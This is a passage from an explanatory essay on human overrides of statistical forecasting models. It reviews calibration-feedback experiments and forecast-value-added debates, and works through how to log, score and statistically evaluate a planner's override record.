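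Feedback did not make people better at choosing when to disagree with the equation. Those without feedback disagreed with it on about 13 of the 60 jurors and were right on about three of those, so they got roughly seven fewer right than the equation. Those with feedback disagreed on about eight and were right on one or two, so they got roughly five fewer right. These figures are approximations from group averages, but the difference of about two cases accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. The gain therefore came from disagreeing less often, as with the recruiter who cut her overrides from 20 to eight.

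People who received the feedback still overestimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. They overestimated by 34 points, compared with 36 points for the others. The feedback was about their judgements in general and came before they saw the equation, so it did not show them how often they would be right when they disagreed with it.

The experiment is still some of the best evidence that overconfidence makes people neglect models, because use of the equation rose when the researchers changed what people knew about themselves. But overconfidence isn't the only cause. In the first two experiments, people who liked statistics also tended to follow the equation more, although this pattern was not clear in the third.

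In *"Are You Really Sure?"*, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to correct people's confidence in themselves: asking them to think of reasons they might be wrong, asking them to treat their confidence as a bet, and showing them feedback on their calibration. In a further experiment, in which people received advice from an AI, calibrating their self-confidence made their final decisions more accurate and made some, but not all, aspects of their reliance on the AI more appropriate. Like Sieck and Arkes's third experiment, this supports the idea that people who judge themselves more accurately use a model better.

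### How the cues relate to outcomes

People can also get feedback about the task itself, such as which symptoms predict a disease. To compare this kind of feedback with calibration feedback, Stone and Opel recruited 84 students who knew little about art history. The students looked at slides of artworks and estimated the probability that each came from the later of two periods, for example the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. They judged 100 slides before training and 100 afterwards, half of them easy and half hard.

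Some of the students saw a graph of their own calibration and got a few minutes of personal advice, especially to avoid extreme probabilities without good reason. Others attended a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period, and a control group did an unrelated task. In the table, positive overconfidence figures mean that confidence exceeded accuracy. The discrimination score measures how well the stated probabilities separated works from the two periods, and higher is better.

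| Training | Slides | Correct, before → after | Overconfidence, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | Hard | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Calibration feedback | Easy | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 points | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Lecture | Hard | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Lecture | Easy | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 points | 0.109 → 0.141 |
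| None | Hard | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| None | Easy | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 points | 0.112 → 0.135 |

Calibration feedback made people less overconfident but did not help them tell the periods apart. They mostly stopped saying 0% or 100% and gave more answers near the middle of the scale. On easy slides, this left them slightly underconfident. The lecture helped people tell the periods apart, but their confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy. On easy slides, they became much more overconfident, perhaps because the lecturer presented each period's features as firm rules.

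The evidence is weaker when each group is compared with the control group, which also changed a little. In that comparison, calibration feedback clearly reduced overconfidence and the lecture clearly improved discrimination, but both only on hard slides. There was less room for improvement on the easy ones.

It makes sense that the two kinds of training had different effects, because someone can learn that she is too sure of herself without learning which cases she got wrong. Even telling people how poor their discrimination is may not improve it. Stone and Opel describe a study by Benson and Önkal in which people forecast the results of football games. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, but feedback on discrimination improved neither their discrimination nor their calibration.

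These students had no model to override. A lecture could help people predict outcomes without helping them improve on a model, because the model may already use everything they learned. If the lecture also makes them more confident, they may override the model more often. They would benefit more from learning what the model leaves out, as participants in Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

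### How confident an AI is

People can also learn how confident to be from a model. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells shown in images were *blasts*, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. For the first 100 images, they saw the correct answer after each estimate. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction instead. They then took a test with neither.

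The AI was right about 94% of the time, but its original probabilities were too cautious. A third of the participants saw these probabilities. Another third saw probabilities the researchers had corrected to match the AI's accuracy, which made most of them close to 0% or 100%. The rest saw only the AI's answer, "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The researchers measured this with a curve that converts stated probabilities into actual frequencies. Leaving out a term for any general bias towards one answer, it is

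log-odds of the actual frequency = α × log-odds of the stated probability

where log-odds is the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. If α is 1, people's probabilities are as extreme as the results justify, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme. Among people who saw the cautious AI, average α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. By this formula, when they said 90%, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time before they saw the AI and about 77% of the time afterwards. In the other two groups, α hardly changed.

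The well-calibrated AI was a poor example for the participants to copy. Its near-certainty about most images was justified because it was nearly always correct, but the participants started out correct only about 70% of the time and already gave too many extreme answers. The cautious AI's level of confidence suited them better.

Accuracy rose by about three or four points in all three groups, and discrimination did not clearly improve more in one than in another. People seem to have copied the AI's general caution without learning which cells to be more cautious about. Suppose someone lowers her confidence in two predictions from 95% and 80% to 85% and 70%. If she had been too sure of both, she is now better calibrated, but she still ranks them in the same order. If she overrides a model only when she feels at least 80% sure, she will override it less often, but still in the cases she felt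 surest about before.

The experiment took place in a single session and tested people working alone, so it doesn't show whether the caution lasts or how it would affect their overrides.

### Their record beside the model's

Liang and colleagues let people compare their own accuracy with an algorithm's. Participants judged whether a subset of moving dots was drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and about 52% of the time on hard ones, which is little better than chance. The algorithm was right 70% of the time on both, so the best strategy was to ignore it on easy displays and follow it on hard ones.

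In the experiment where people first had to ask for the algorithm's advice, 162 students knew how accurate it was. After each block of 80 displays, half of them saw their own scores on easy and hard displays and how often they had asked for advice. Overall, this feedback did not change how often they asked. Among people who had practised only on easy displays, those who received feedback asked for advice on 15% of displays, compared with 24% for those who did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that these people may have used the scores to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

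Practice on the hard displays, with feedback on the results, was more useful. People who had this practice asked for advice on 40% of the hard displays in the test. People without it asked on 30%, and both groups asked on only 8% of the easy displays. The practice seems to have taught people when they needed help, though it did not make them noticeably better at seeing the dots move.

In the last experiment, 65 people saw the algorithm's scores next to their own after each block. About half also received a hint that they would do best by following the algorithm on every hard display, and after each block they learned how much better or worse that strategy would have done. The group with the hint asked for advice on 56% of the hard displays and scored 65% on them, compared with 47% and 63% for the group without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

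Even with an explicit comparison and instructions, people followed the best strategy only about half the time. The rest of the time, they may have been testing the algorithm or trying to improve their own skill. Requests for advice on hard displays rose over the course of the experiment, and people usually accepted the advice they requested. But everyone in this experiment saw the algorithm's scores, so without a control group we can't tell what effect the comparison itself had. More people asked for advice than in the previous experiment, but Liang and colleagues had also changed the bonus to reward good scores on hard displays.

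This task also made it unusually easy to know when to defer, because people could see which displays were hard. A recruiter gets no such warning when she feels sure about a candidate whom the model can judge more accurately than she can.

The closest field test comes from the drug company whose managers gave their own forecasts too much weight. In *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, Legerstee and Franses (2011) followed 21 managers, each responsible for a different country, before and after a session at head office in August and September 2007. The company showed the managers how they had been changing the program's forecasts and how accurate their own forecasts had been, and explained how the program worked. The figures here come from the working paper, not the version published in the *Journal of Forecasting* in 2014.

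| Measure | 13 months before | 3 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Forecasts raised | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Average size of adjustment, relative to the model's forecast | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Forecasts made more accurate | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| Forecasts made less accurate | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| Managers' average error minus the model's | 10 units | −70 units |

The managers made smaller adjustments relative to the program's forecasts and raised fewer of them. On average, their forecasts went from slightly less accurate than the program's to more accurate. But by the usual statistical standard, this gain could be due to chance, even though Legerstee and Franses used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find an improvement. With errors measured as a percentage of sales, the managers' forecasts went from 1.8 points worse than the program's to 0.2 points worse,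 a change that could easily be due to chance.

The managers' override hit rate hardly changed. Excluding the few ties, they beat the program in 49.6% of cases before the session and 50.8% afterwards, so they were still about as likely to make a forecast worse as better. As in Sieck and Arkes's third experiment, there is better evidence that people moved closer to the model than that they learned when to depart from it.

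The effect also varied a lot between managers. Fourteen of the 21 reduced the average size of their adjustments relative to the program's forecasts, and 13 improved their accuracy relative to the program. Eight changed every forecast both before and after the session. Before the session, no manager had left more than about 3% of forecasts unchanged, but afterwards one left about 30% unchanged.

The managers who reduced their adjustments most also tended to gain most in accuracy. One would expect this if they had been adjusting too much, but regression to the mean could explain part of it. Before the session, one manager's adjustments averaged 106% of the program's forecasts, and such an extreme figure would probably have fallen even without feedback.

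The company trained all 21 managers, so Legerstee and Franses had no control group. Something else that changed in late 2007 could have improved the managers' forecasts relative to the program's. Legerstee and Franses also could not tell whether the managers responded to their accuracy figures, the description of their habits or the explanation of the program. The accuracy figures may not have caused the improvement, since Legerstee and Franses cite a 1996 laboratory study by Remus and colleagues in which such figures helped forecasters no more than seeing the outcomes did.

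The follow-up lasted only three months because another company bought the firm in 2008 and many of the managers left. If the firm had trained half the managers in September and the rest in January, comparing the two groups before January would have shown how much of the change the training caused.

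## How should a person's override record be measured and reported?

The drug company could compare its managers' forecasts with the program's because it had kept both. To make the same comparison, an organisation needs to log the model's recommendation as well as the final decision.

### The override log

Suppose a planner reviews 400 sales forecasts in a year and changes 50 of them. For each change, the log needs five entries.

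| Entry | When to record it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | Before the planner can change it | 500 units |
| Final forecast | When the company commits to an order | 620 units |
| Reason | With the change | New customer expected to order 100 |
| Probability that the change will beat the model | With the change | 80% |
| Outcome | When it is known | 540 units sold |

In this example the model's forecast was off by 40 units and the planner's by 80, so the override made the forecast worse. The log should also include the 350 forecasts she left unchanged, because they show how selective she was. Those entries don't need a reason or probability.

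*FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) describes a similar file for *forecast value added*, a method companies use to check whether each step in their forecasting improves accuracy. The file contains the forecasts and the actual sales, but not the planner's reasons or probabilities. A company that forecasts 100 products weekly would fill 5,200 rows in a year.

The software should save the model's forecast automatically, because the model may change before anyone checks the results. Joannes Vermorel, who runs the supply-chain software company Lokad, raised a related problem in a debate there. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 to 120, and a week later the model's own forecast rises to 110. She may still want 120, or she may want to add 20 to the new figure. To avoid this ambiguity, the log should record the model's forecast and the planner's as they stood when the company placed its order.

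The company also has to define what counts as beating the model. It can mean being closer to the outcome when the prediction is a number, or being right when the model is wrong on a yes-or-no prediction. The terms need defining too, since "sales" can mean orders, shipments or purchases in shops. In 1957 Lorie complained that forecasters found it "distressingly easy" to use such broad terms, according to SAS's *Brilliant forecasting article from 1957!!! (Part 3)* (2015). He also wanted forecasters to record their methods.

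The form should ask "How likely is your forecast to be closer than the model's?" rather than "Are you sure?" The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, warns that people at work tend to feel they should answer yes to "Are you sure?" It also recommends logging predictions before a decision, so that hindsight can't change them. A planner who enters a probability below 50% expects the model to be more accurate, so she must be overriding it for another reason, such as to hold spare stock.

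Recording the reason for each override from a short list of categories, with room for a note, would make later comparisons possible. In a 2023 version of their study of 147,000 forecasts, Fildes and colleagues noted that none of the datasets documented why planners had made their adjustments (quoted in Doherty, 2024, *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*), so the researchers had to infer the reasons from the planners' behaviour.

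### Value added on the same cases

For numerical forecasts, value added is

value added = model's average error − final forecasts' average error

Both averages must cover the same cases, so the planner's changed forecasts should be compared with the model's original forecasts for the same 50 products. If hers miss by 57 units on average and the model's originals missed by 60, she reduced the average error by three units per override, or about 0.4 units per forecast across all 400. Comparing her 57 with an average miss of 30 on the forecasts she left unchanged could be misleading, because she may have chosen the products that are hardest to predict.

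If a person's overrides of yes-or-no predictions help in 28 of 400 cases and hurt in 22, they raise accuracy by 6 ÷ 400, or 1.5 percentage points. Overrides of numerical forecasts could help just as often and still reduce accuracy overall, because a few large mistakes can outweigh many small gains. In that case, the regression slope from the forecasting studies can show whether the adjustments were too large.

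### Scoring the stated probabilities

Suppose the planner chose one of three probabilities for each of her 50 overrides.

| Stated probability | Overrides | Beat the model | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| All (average 74%) | 50 | 28 | 56% |

To calculate her Brier score, the company counts the outcome as 1 if she beat the model and 0 if she didn't. Her score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. But the total combines two different skills, which a standard formula separates:

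Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

*Calibration error* is the average of (stated probability − hit rate at that probability)², counting each override once:

[20 × (0.6 − 0.4)² + 20 × (0.8 − 0.6)² + 10 × (0.9 − 0.8)²] ÷ 50 = 0.034

*Discrimination* is the average of (hit rate at that probability − overall hit rate)²:

[20 × (0.4 − 0.56)² + 20 × (0.6 − 0.56)² + 10 × (0.8 − 0.56)²] ÷ 50 = 0.022

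*Uncertainty* is the overall hit rate multiplied by the miss rate, or 0.56 × 0.44 = 0.246. It is the score she would get by stating 56% every time. Her probabilities were too high, which worsened her score by 0.034, but she won more often when she was surer, which improved it by 0.022. The formula is exact only if everyone chooses from a fixed list of probabilities, so the form should include one.

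The discrimination figure is only weak evidence that her confidence is informative. With only 50 overrides in three groups, chance alone would produce a figure of about 0.010 on average, even if her confidence were unrelated to her results. Differences between the groups as large as hers would arise by chance about one time in ten.

A person can have a good Brier score and still make bad overrides. Someone who gives every override a 10% chance of beating the model, and succeeds 10% of the time, scores 0.09. That is far better than this planner's score, even though 90% of those overrides fail. The Brier score measures how well people know their chances, so a report should include it alongside value added, not in place of it.

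### How much 50 overrides can show

A hit rate of 56% looks like evidence that the planner improves on the model. The standard error of a hit rate is

√(hit rate × (1 − hit rate) ÷ number of overrides)

which here is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 42% to 70%. Her record is therefore compatible with skill well above the model's and with overrides that mostly do harm.

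A company needs many more cases to tell skill from luck. The table shows how many overrides it takes to distinguish a true hit rate from 50%, using a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True hit rate | Overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 50 |

A planner who makes 50 overrides a year and has a true hit rate of 55% would need more than 15 years of records for a test to reliably detect her skill. With 50 overrides, the same test would detect it less than one time in ten.

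These figures assume that the overrides are independent. If the planner hears that a rival's factory has closed and raises the forecasts for 40 products, the log gains 40 rows but she has made one judgement. A common correction multiplies the number needed by

1 + (overrides per batch − 1) × correlation within a batch

If she makes overrides in batches of ten and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.3, the company would need 3.7 times as many overrides, or almost 2,900 instead of 780. It should at least give overrides with a common cause the same label, so that it can count her separate judgements.

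Overconfidence can be detected from far fewer overrides. The planner's stated probabilities imply that she expected to beat the model in 37 of the 50 cases. If those probabilities had been accurate and the cases independent, the chance of her winning 28 or fewer would have been less than 1 in 200. Fifty overrides are therefore enough to show that she was overconfident, but far too few to show whether she should have left the model alone.

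### Why her colleagues' results matter

The other planners' records can help to interpret hers. Suppose they beat the model 40% of the time on average. A planner who gets 56% in one year was probably lucky as well as good, so the best estimate of her true hit rate lies between 40% and 56%. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage*:

estimate = (her successes + weight × group's hit rate) ÷ (her overrides + weight)

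The weight is how many observations the group's average counts as. If it is 50, her estimated hit rate is (28 + 50 × 0.40) ÷ (50 + 50), or 48%. The 95% range is about 38% to 58%, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that her true hit rate is above 50%.

A weight of 50 implies that planners' true hit rates have a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If the rates vary more than that, her own record should count for more.

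| Spread of true hit rates (standard deviation) | Weight on the group | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | about 195 | 43% |
| 7 points | about 50 | 48% |
| 14 points | about 11 | 53% |

The company can estimate this spread from its own data. If each planner has made 50 overrides, chance alone would give their hit rates a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is about ten points, real differences between planners account for roughly half of the variance, because 10² is about twice 7². With few planners, this estimate will be rough, so the company should show how the result changes under other weights.

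Shrinkage also assumes that her colleagues are a fair comparison. Their average is weak evidence about her if she is the only planner who talks to customers, or if she handles new products while they handle parts with 15 years of sales data.

Ranking people by their raw hit rates would make the problem of chance worse. If 20 planners all had a true hit rate of 50% and each made 50 overrides, the best would typically score about 63% and the worst about 37%. A manager could easily ask the top planner to train the bottom one, although they are equally skilled. People with few overrides are especially likely to rank near the top or bottom. One of these planners would have about a one-in-six chance of at least seven hits in ten overrides, but almost no chance of at least 70 in 100.

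### Splitting the record

The average effect of overrides can hide large differences between products. At Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer-goods company that Gilliland describes, overrides made forecasts two percentage points worse on average. The company's analysts used histograms to see how results varied within a product group, so that they could find products that needed attention.

Splitting overrides by direction first is sensible for sales forecasts, since upward and downward adjustments have such different records. Size and reason are also worth checking. But each split leaves fewer cases per group, and the hit rate for a group of 25 overrides has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A company would need about 390 overrides in each group to detect a difference between true hit rates of 45% and 55%.

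Splitting the planner's overrides by direction, two sizes and three reasons would create 12 groups of about four each. If she had no skill and each group had exactly four overrides, she would have a 54% chance of winning all four in at least one group. She might then conclude that she was especially good at that kind of override.

The company should choose one or two ways to split each planner's record before looking at the results, and pool all planners' overrides for finer splits. If 12 planners average 30 overrides each prompted by news from a customer, the company has 360 cases for judging that kind of reason. It still needs to check that one planner or one large customer doesn't account for most of them.

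### When the decision changes the outcome

An override can affect the sales figures used to judge it. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units and a planner cuts this to 80. The company stocks 80 and sells out, although customers wanted 100. The planner's forecast looks perfect because her decision kept sales at 80. The log should therefore mark products that sold out and use an estimate of demand instead of sales where one is available.

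One solution to the more serious selective-labels problem in hiring and bail is a random audit. The person records her override as usual, but in some randomly chosen cases the model's recommendation stands.

Suppose a firm does this with 200 of a manager's overrides in hiring for entry-level jobs. It hires the manager's candidate in 100 randomly chosen cases and the model's candidate in the other 100. If 75 of her choices and 80 of the model's stay for a year, the estimated effect of her overrides is −5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −17 to +7. If the firm had hired the model's candidate in only one randomly chosen case in five, with the same success rates, the interval would have been about −19 to +9.

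The manager must record her choice before the lottery. If she already knew the result, she could save her doubtful overrides for cases where the model's choice would be used anyway. The new employees' supervisors shouldn't know whether the manager or the model chose them, in case they give one group more help. The audit measures only average effects. The firm sees how only one candidate does in each case, so it can't tell whether a particular override beat the model or calculate an ordinary hit rate or Brier score. It can still check whether the average gain was larger when the manager said she was more confident.

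A lottery is acceptable only where either choice would be reasonable and a mistake would do little harm. It should not decide whether someone goes to jail or gets urgent treatment. For medical scans, a hospital could instead ask independent experts to review a random sample of overrides, which would not change the patients' care. Results from low-risk cases may not apply to serious ones, where people may take more care or have different information.

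### Choosing the benchmark

A person looks more skilled when compared with a worse model. In an example from Gilliland, a *naive forecast*, which repeats the last sales figure, has an average error of 50%. The company's statistical model has an error of 40%, and the final forecast, which people have adjusted, has an error of 42%. The final forecast is eight points better than the naive forecast but two points worse than the model's. If the company compared it only with the naive forecast, the people who adjusted it would get credit for the model's accuracy.

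The main benchmark for an override should be the model that the company would otherwise have used. A second benchmark can show whether that model was any good. One option is the same model corrected for bias by adding its average past error to each new forecast. A planner has shown skill in choosing which forecasts to override only if she beats the corrected version too.

Both forecasts must also use information available at the same time. SAS's *Forecast Value Added Q&A (Part 4)* (2013) gives the example of a product that takes four months to arrive from overseas. The company should judge the forecast it made four months ahead, and build the naive forecast from the sales figures available then. A naive forecast built from last month's sales would have an unfair advantage, because the planner had not seen those figures when she made her forecast.

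A benchmark that is easy to calculate may still be impractical. If a shop sells 1,000 units in the last week of the year and 100 in the first week of the next, a naive forecast drops by 900 from one week to the next. Gilliland suggests that a company wanting to replace its current process should consider a steadier method, such as a moving average. It should also check that the replacement is more accurate than the current process.

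### Unequal costs

The hit rate weights every success and failure equally. If 30 overrides save £100 each and 20 cost £200 each, the hit rate is 60% but the company loses £1,000 overall. SAS's *FVA Interview with Jonathon Karelse* (2015) recommends weighting accuracy measures by profit, but notes that reliable profit data may not exist. The company should set the weights before it sees the results, so that nobody can choose weights that favour a particular planner.

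Unequal losses and gains also change which of a person's overrides were worth making. The next table uses the same 50 overrides and shows what would have happened if the planner had kept only those she was surest about. The last column assumes that a harmful override loses twice as much as a helpful one gains.

| Overrides kept | Helpful | Harmful | Net gain, equal costs | Net gain, harm counts double |
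|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 22 | +6 | −16 |
| At least 80% sure | 20 | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| 90% sure | 8 | 2 | +6 | +4 |

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024) applies the same kind of calculation to forecasts of nuclear proliferation. Acting whenever experts gave at least a 30% chance over five years would have caught 82% of the events, with false alarms in 4% of the cases where nothing happened. Whether that is a good rule depends on how harmful a missed event and a false alarm would each be. The planner should also test any cut-off on later overrides, because the cut-off that does best in a small sample will usually look better than it is.

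### Forecast value added and its critics

Companies have measured overrides in this way for years. Gilliland, who worked for the software company SAS, defines forecast value added as the change in a performance measure attributable to one step or person. A company that consults sales, marketing and senior managers in turn can measure the error after each has changed the forecast. If a step makes forecasts worse, or has no clear effect, the company can consider dropping it.

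Some companies also use the results to change behaviour. Cisco showed them to senior managers. At the mattress company Tempur-Pedic, Eric Wilson stopped requiring salespeople to adjust every forecast and challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer. Gilliland says this reduced frivolous adjustments, but he gives no figures or comparison group.

Doherty argues that the method is useful once, to show overconfident planners how poor their changes are, but wasteful as a permanent practice. He mainly objects that it can't distinguish insight from luck. If a marketing manager raises a forecast for apples because he has a new slogan, and sales rise for some other reason, the company will still credit him with improving the forecast.

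He is right about a single override, and right that an accuracy score can't confirm the manager's explanation. But he goes too far when he says more data wouldn't help. Over hundreds of independent overrides, uninformed changes should usually make forecasts less accurate. If the manager keeps beating a well-corrected model, his changes probably contain useful information, even if he misunderstands why they work.

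Doherty's point about money is stronger. Lokad's *Show me the money* (2024) gives an example in which people raise a forecast from 50 units to 55 and make it more accurate. But if the supplier sells only boxes of 50, and a second box wouldn't pay for itself, the company orders one box either way and gains nothing from the review it paid for. A company can avoid this mistake by recording the order that would have followed from each forecast and counting the cost of the planner's time.

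Doherty also warns that people may change forecasts just to look useful once managers judge them by their value added. He objects that the method treats the future as a single number when planners need a range of possible sales. He argues for improving the model rather than continuing to ask people for changes, citing the M5 forecasting competition, which used Walmart sales data and in which the 50 best methods all used machine learning.

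*Foresight* published five replies with Doherty's article, including Baker's *FVA* (2024) and de Kok's *Using FVA the Right Way* (2024). Jeff Baker, a consultant who teaches supply-chain management at MIT, then defended the practice against Vermorel in the Lokad debate. He said planners should make substantial changes rather than small tweaks, state their assumptions, and check afterwards whether those assumptions were right. He described a sales leader who asked people in a meeting what new information they had, heard there was none, and left the model's forecast alone.

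Baker pointed out that 92% of the M5 entrants lost to a simple benchmark, so a company can't assume that its own sophisticated model will be good. He also said that de Kok had developed a version of value added for forecasts that give a range of probabilities. He cited a survey of eight companies in which cutting forecast error by 1% reduced the costs of forecasting too high by about $1.7 million per billion dollars of revenue, and the costs of forecasting too low by about $1 million. Even if those averages are right, they don't show that any particular override saved money.

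Vermorel wanted people to give their information to the model's builders instead of changing its output. If marketing reports how much it will spend on a promotion, the builders can test on past data whether that figure improves the forecasts, without waiting months for new results. Baker agreed that companies should automate inputs that prove valuable, but thought that people would still have to judge unrepeatable events. If a reason keeps appearing beside successful changes in an override log, it is a good candidate to add to the model. Rare events will remain hard to evaluate however carefully the company records them.

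All three men have a commercial interest in the answer, since Doherty and Vermorel work for a company that sells automated decisions and Baker advises companies on planning. They disagree mostly about whether companies should keep paying for overrides. If planners are going to make overrides anyway, an accurate record is better than each planner's impression of her own results.

### A one-page report

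The report below combines the invented results for the planner. Before opening it, she should write down how many of her 50 overrides she thinks beat the model.

| Measure | Result | 95% range or comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts reviewed | 400 | Changed 50 (12.5%) |
| Her guess, before seeing the results | ___ of 50 | Actual: 28 of 50 |
| Override hit rate | 56% | 42% to 70% |
| Estimate after shrinkage | 48% | 38% to 58%; colleagues average 40% |
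| Error saved per override | 3 units | −6 to +12 units |
| Error saved against the bias-corrected model | −1 unit | −10 to +8 units |
| Money saved per override | £20 | −£60 to +£100, before the cost of her time |
| Average stated probability | 74% | 18 points above her hit rate |
| Brier score | 0.258 | 0.25 for always saying 50% |
| Calibration error | 0.034 | 0 is perfect |
| Discrimination | 0.022 | About 0.010 expected by chance |
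| Forecasts raised | 14 of 30 beat the model | 29% to 65% |
| Forecasts lowered | 14 of 20 beat the model | 50% to 90% |

A short comment should explain that she was too confident, but that the company can't yet tell whether her changes help. The gap between raised and lowered forecasts could also be due to chance. The report should include two or three of her best and worst overrides, with her original reasons. These should be chosen by a fixed rule, such as the largest gains and losses, so that neither she nor her manager can pick the examples.

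### Which of these choices have experiments behind them?

Sieck and Arkes's third experiment gives some support for showing people a summary of their calibration and making them engage with it. This is why the report starts with the planner's guess. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a review of 56 studies of learners, which found that predicting one's performance and then checking it was among the more effective ways to improve calibration.

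The report should state the direction of the person's error as well as its size. The same consultancy describes a 2024 study by Kelly and Mandel in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts on estimation tasks but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. A general warning about overconfidence could therefore discourage a planner who already makes too few changes.

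Experiments on hindsight provide part of the case for recording probabilities in advance, but that case doesn't rest on a trial of override logs. The case for same-case comparisons, strong benchmarks, intervals, shrinkage and random audits is statistical, because they give better estimates if their assumptions hold. The feedback experiments didn't test whether people who see such estimates make better decisions. A planner whose overrides beat the model in 28 of 50 cases may think that a shrunken estimate of 48% punishes her for her colleagues' mistakes, which is one reason to print the raw count beside it.

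## When should a person defer to the model?

A planner who disagrees with the model today can't wait 15 years for a record that shows which of them to trust. The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout would tell her to follow the model in nearly every case.

### The argument against making exceptions

Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, describe experts who accept that a formula will be right more often in the long run but deny that this settles the case in front of them. They compare this with an old puzzle about probability, in which 99 of 100 cards are red. Anyone who has to bet on the next card should bet on red, even though that card is either red or not and the other 99 can't change that.

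In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, Bishop and Trout use the term *selective defection* to mean generally following a rule but overriding it when a case seems exceptional. They point out that when an expert disagrees with a more accurate rule, the rule will usually be right, but a few well-chosen overrides may still be justified.

The argument therefore depends on evidence about how well people choose when to override a rule. Bishop and Trout cite research from 1966 to 1984 in which people were given a rule and allowed to override it. These people typically saw more exceptions than there were, and predicted less accurately than the rule alone. Expertise usually made no difference.

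People may overrule a model partly because they can explain almost anything. Americans in the south-east buy more "muscle cars", such as Mustangs and Camaros, than people in other regions. Stock-car racing and rural poverty are an easy explanation, but they fit poorly with the fact that the typical buyer also cooks with a wok, uses a fax machine and buys flowers for special events. A person who thinks of a convincing story about a case may believe she knows why the model doesn't apply to it.

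How many mistaken exceptions can a person make before her overrides do more harm than good? Suppose that 1,000 cases include ten true broken legs, in which the model is wrong and she is right. The model is right in 80% of the other 990 cases. She spots all ten broken legs but also mistakes 40 other cases for broken legs.

| Cases she overrides | Number | Helpful | Harmful | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
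| True broken legs | 10 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Imagined broken legs | 40 | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| All | 50 | 18 | 32 | −14 |

She would have done better to follow the model every time, even when the broken leg was real. If she had imagined only ten broken legs, she would have gained four cases overall, and at about 17 she would have broken even. So overriding the model selectively can work for someone who rarely sees exceptions that aren't there.

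Some people do seem to choose well enough when to override a model. The macroeconomists McNees studied improved on their own models more often than not, and according to *Man vs. Model?* (1990), forecasters who adjusted their models also tended to be more accurate than three other models that nobody adjusted. Bishop and Trout say that experts may improve on a rule if they have a well-tested theory of the subject, especially if it points to a fact that the rule doesn't use. But they expect the advantage to last only until someone adds the fact to the rule.

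### True broken legs

A psychologist told Bishop and Trout about a rule he had developed to predict whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend. He admitted that people should correct its prediction if it gave a dead person any chance of reoffending. Nobody would object to that correction, but much weaker facts can seem just as decisive.

Bayes' rule shows how strong a new fact must be to justify overriding a model. Suppose a model's yes-or-no predictions are right 90% of the time in similar cases, so the odds are 9 to 1 that its current prediction is right. A new fact makes the model more likely to be wrong than right only if it is more than nine times as common when the model is wrong as when it is right. If the model predicts that someone will go to the cinema, learning that the person has a broken leg easily passes this test. A fact that is only twice as common when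 the model is wrong lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, which still leaves the model with an 82% chance of being right.

The same fact could justify overriding a less certain model. If the model has only a 60% chance of being right, the odds in its favor are 1.5 to 1, and a fact that is twice as common when the model is wrong as when it is right is enough to make the model more likely wrong than right. In either case, this reasoning works only if the model doesn't already use the fact. Otherwise, the person counts it twice.

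Meehl advised departing from a well-tested rule when the "situation is as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom". This is sensible for someone who can't estimate how strong a fact is, though she will miss some good overrides based on weaker facts. Bishop and Trout add that she should return to the rule for the next case, because each exception may weaken the habit of following it.

### Private information

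Someone may know many small things that the model doesn't, none of them decisive on its own. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to test whether such knowledge is useful. They check whether an expert can distinguish between cases that an algorithm can't tell apart. They also use the results to decide where to add the expert's judgement to the algorithm's predictions.

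Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 job applicants a 70% chance of succeeding and recommends hiring anyone above 50%. A recruiter meets them all, likes 400 and has doubts about 600. Of the 400 she likes, 320 (80%) would succeed, as would 380 (63%) of the 600 she doubts. Her judgment adds information to the model's prediction, but she would be wrong to reject the people she doubts, because most of them would succeed. Her information would help her decide whom to hire first if there were too few jobs for everyone.

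People also tend to give their private information too much weight. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie separated the part of professional economic forecasters' revisions that public information explained from the rest. They found that forecasters overreacted to the remaining information for almost every variable and time horizon. That information may not all be private, but the result gives the planner a reason to make a smaller change than her news seems to justify.

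### A model built for different conditions

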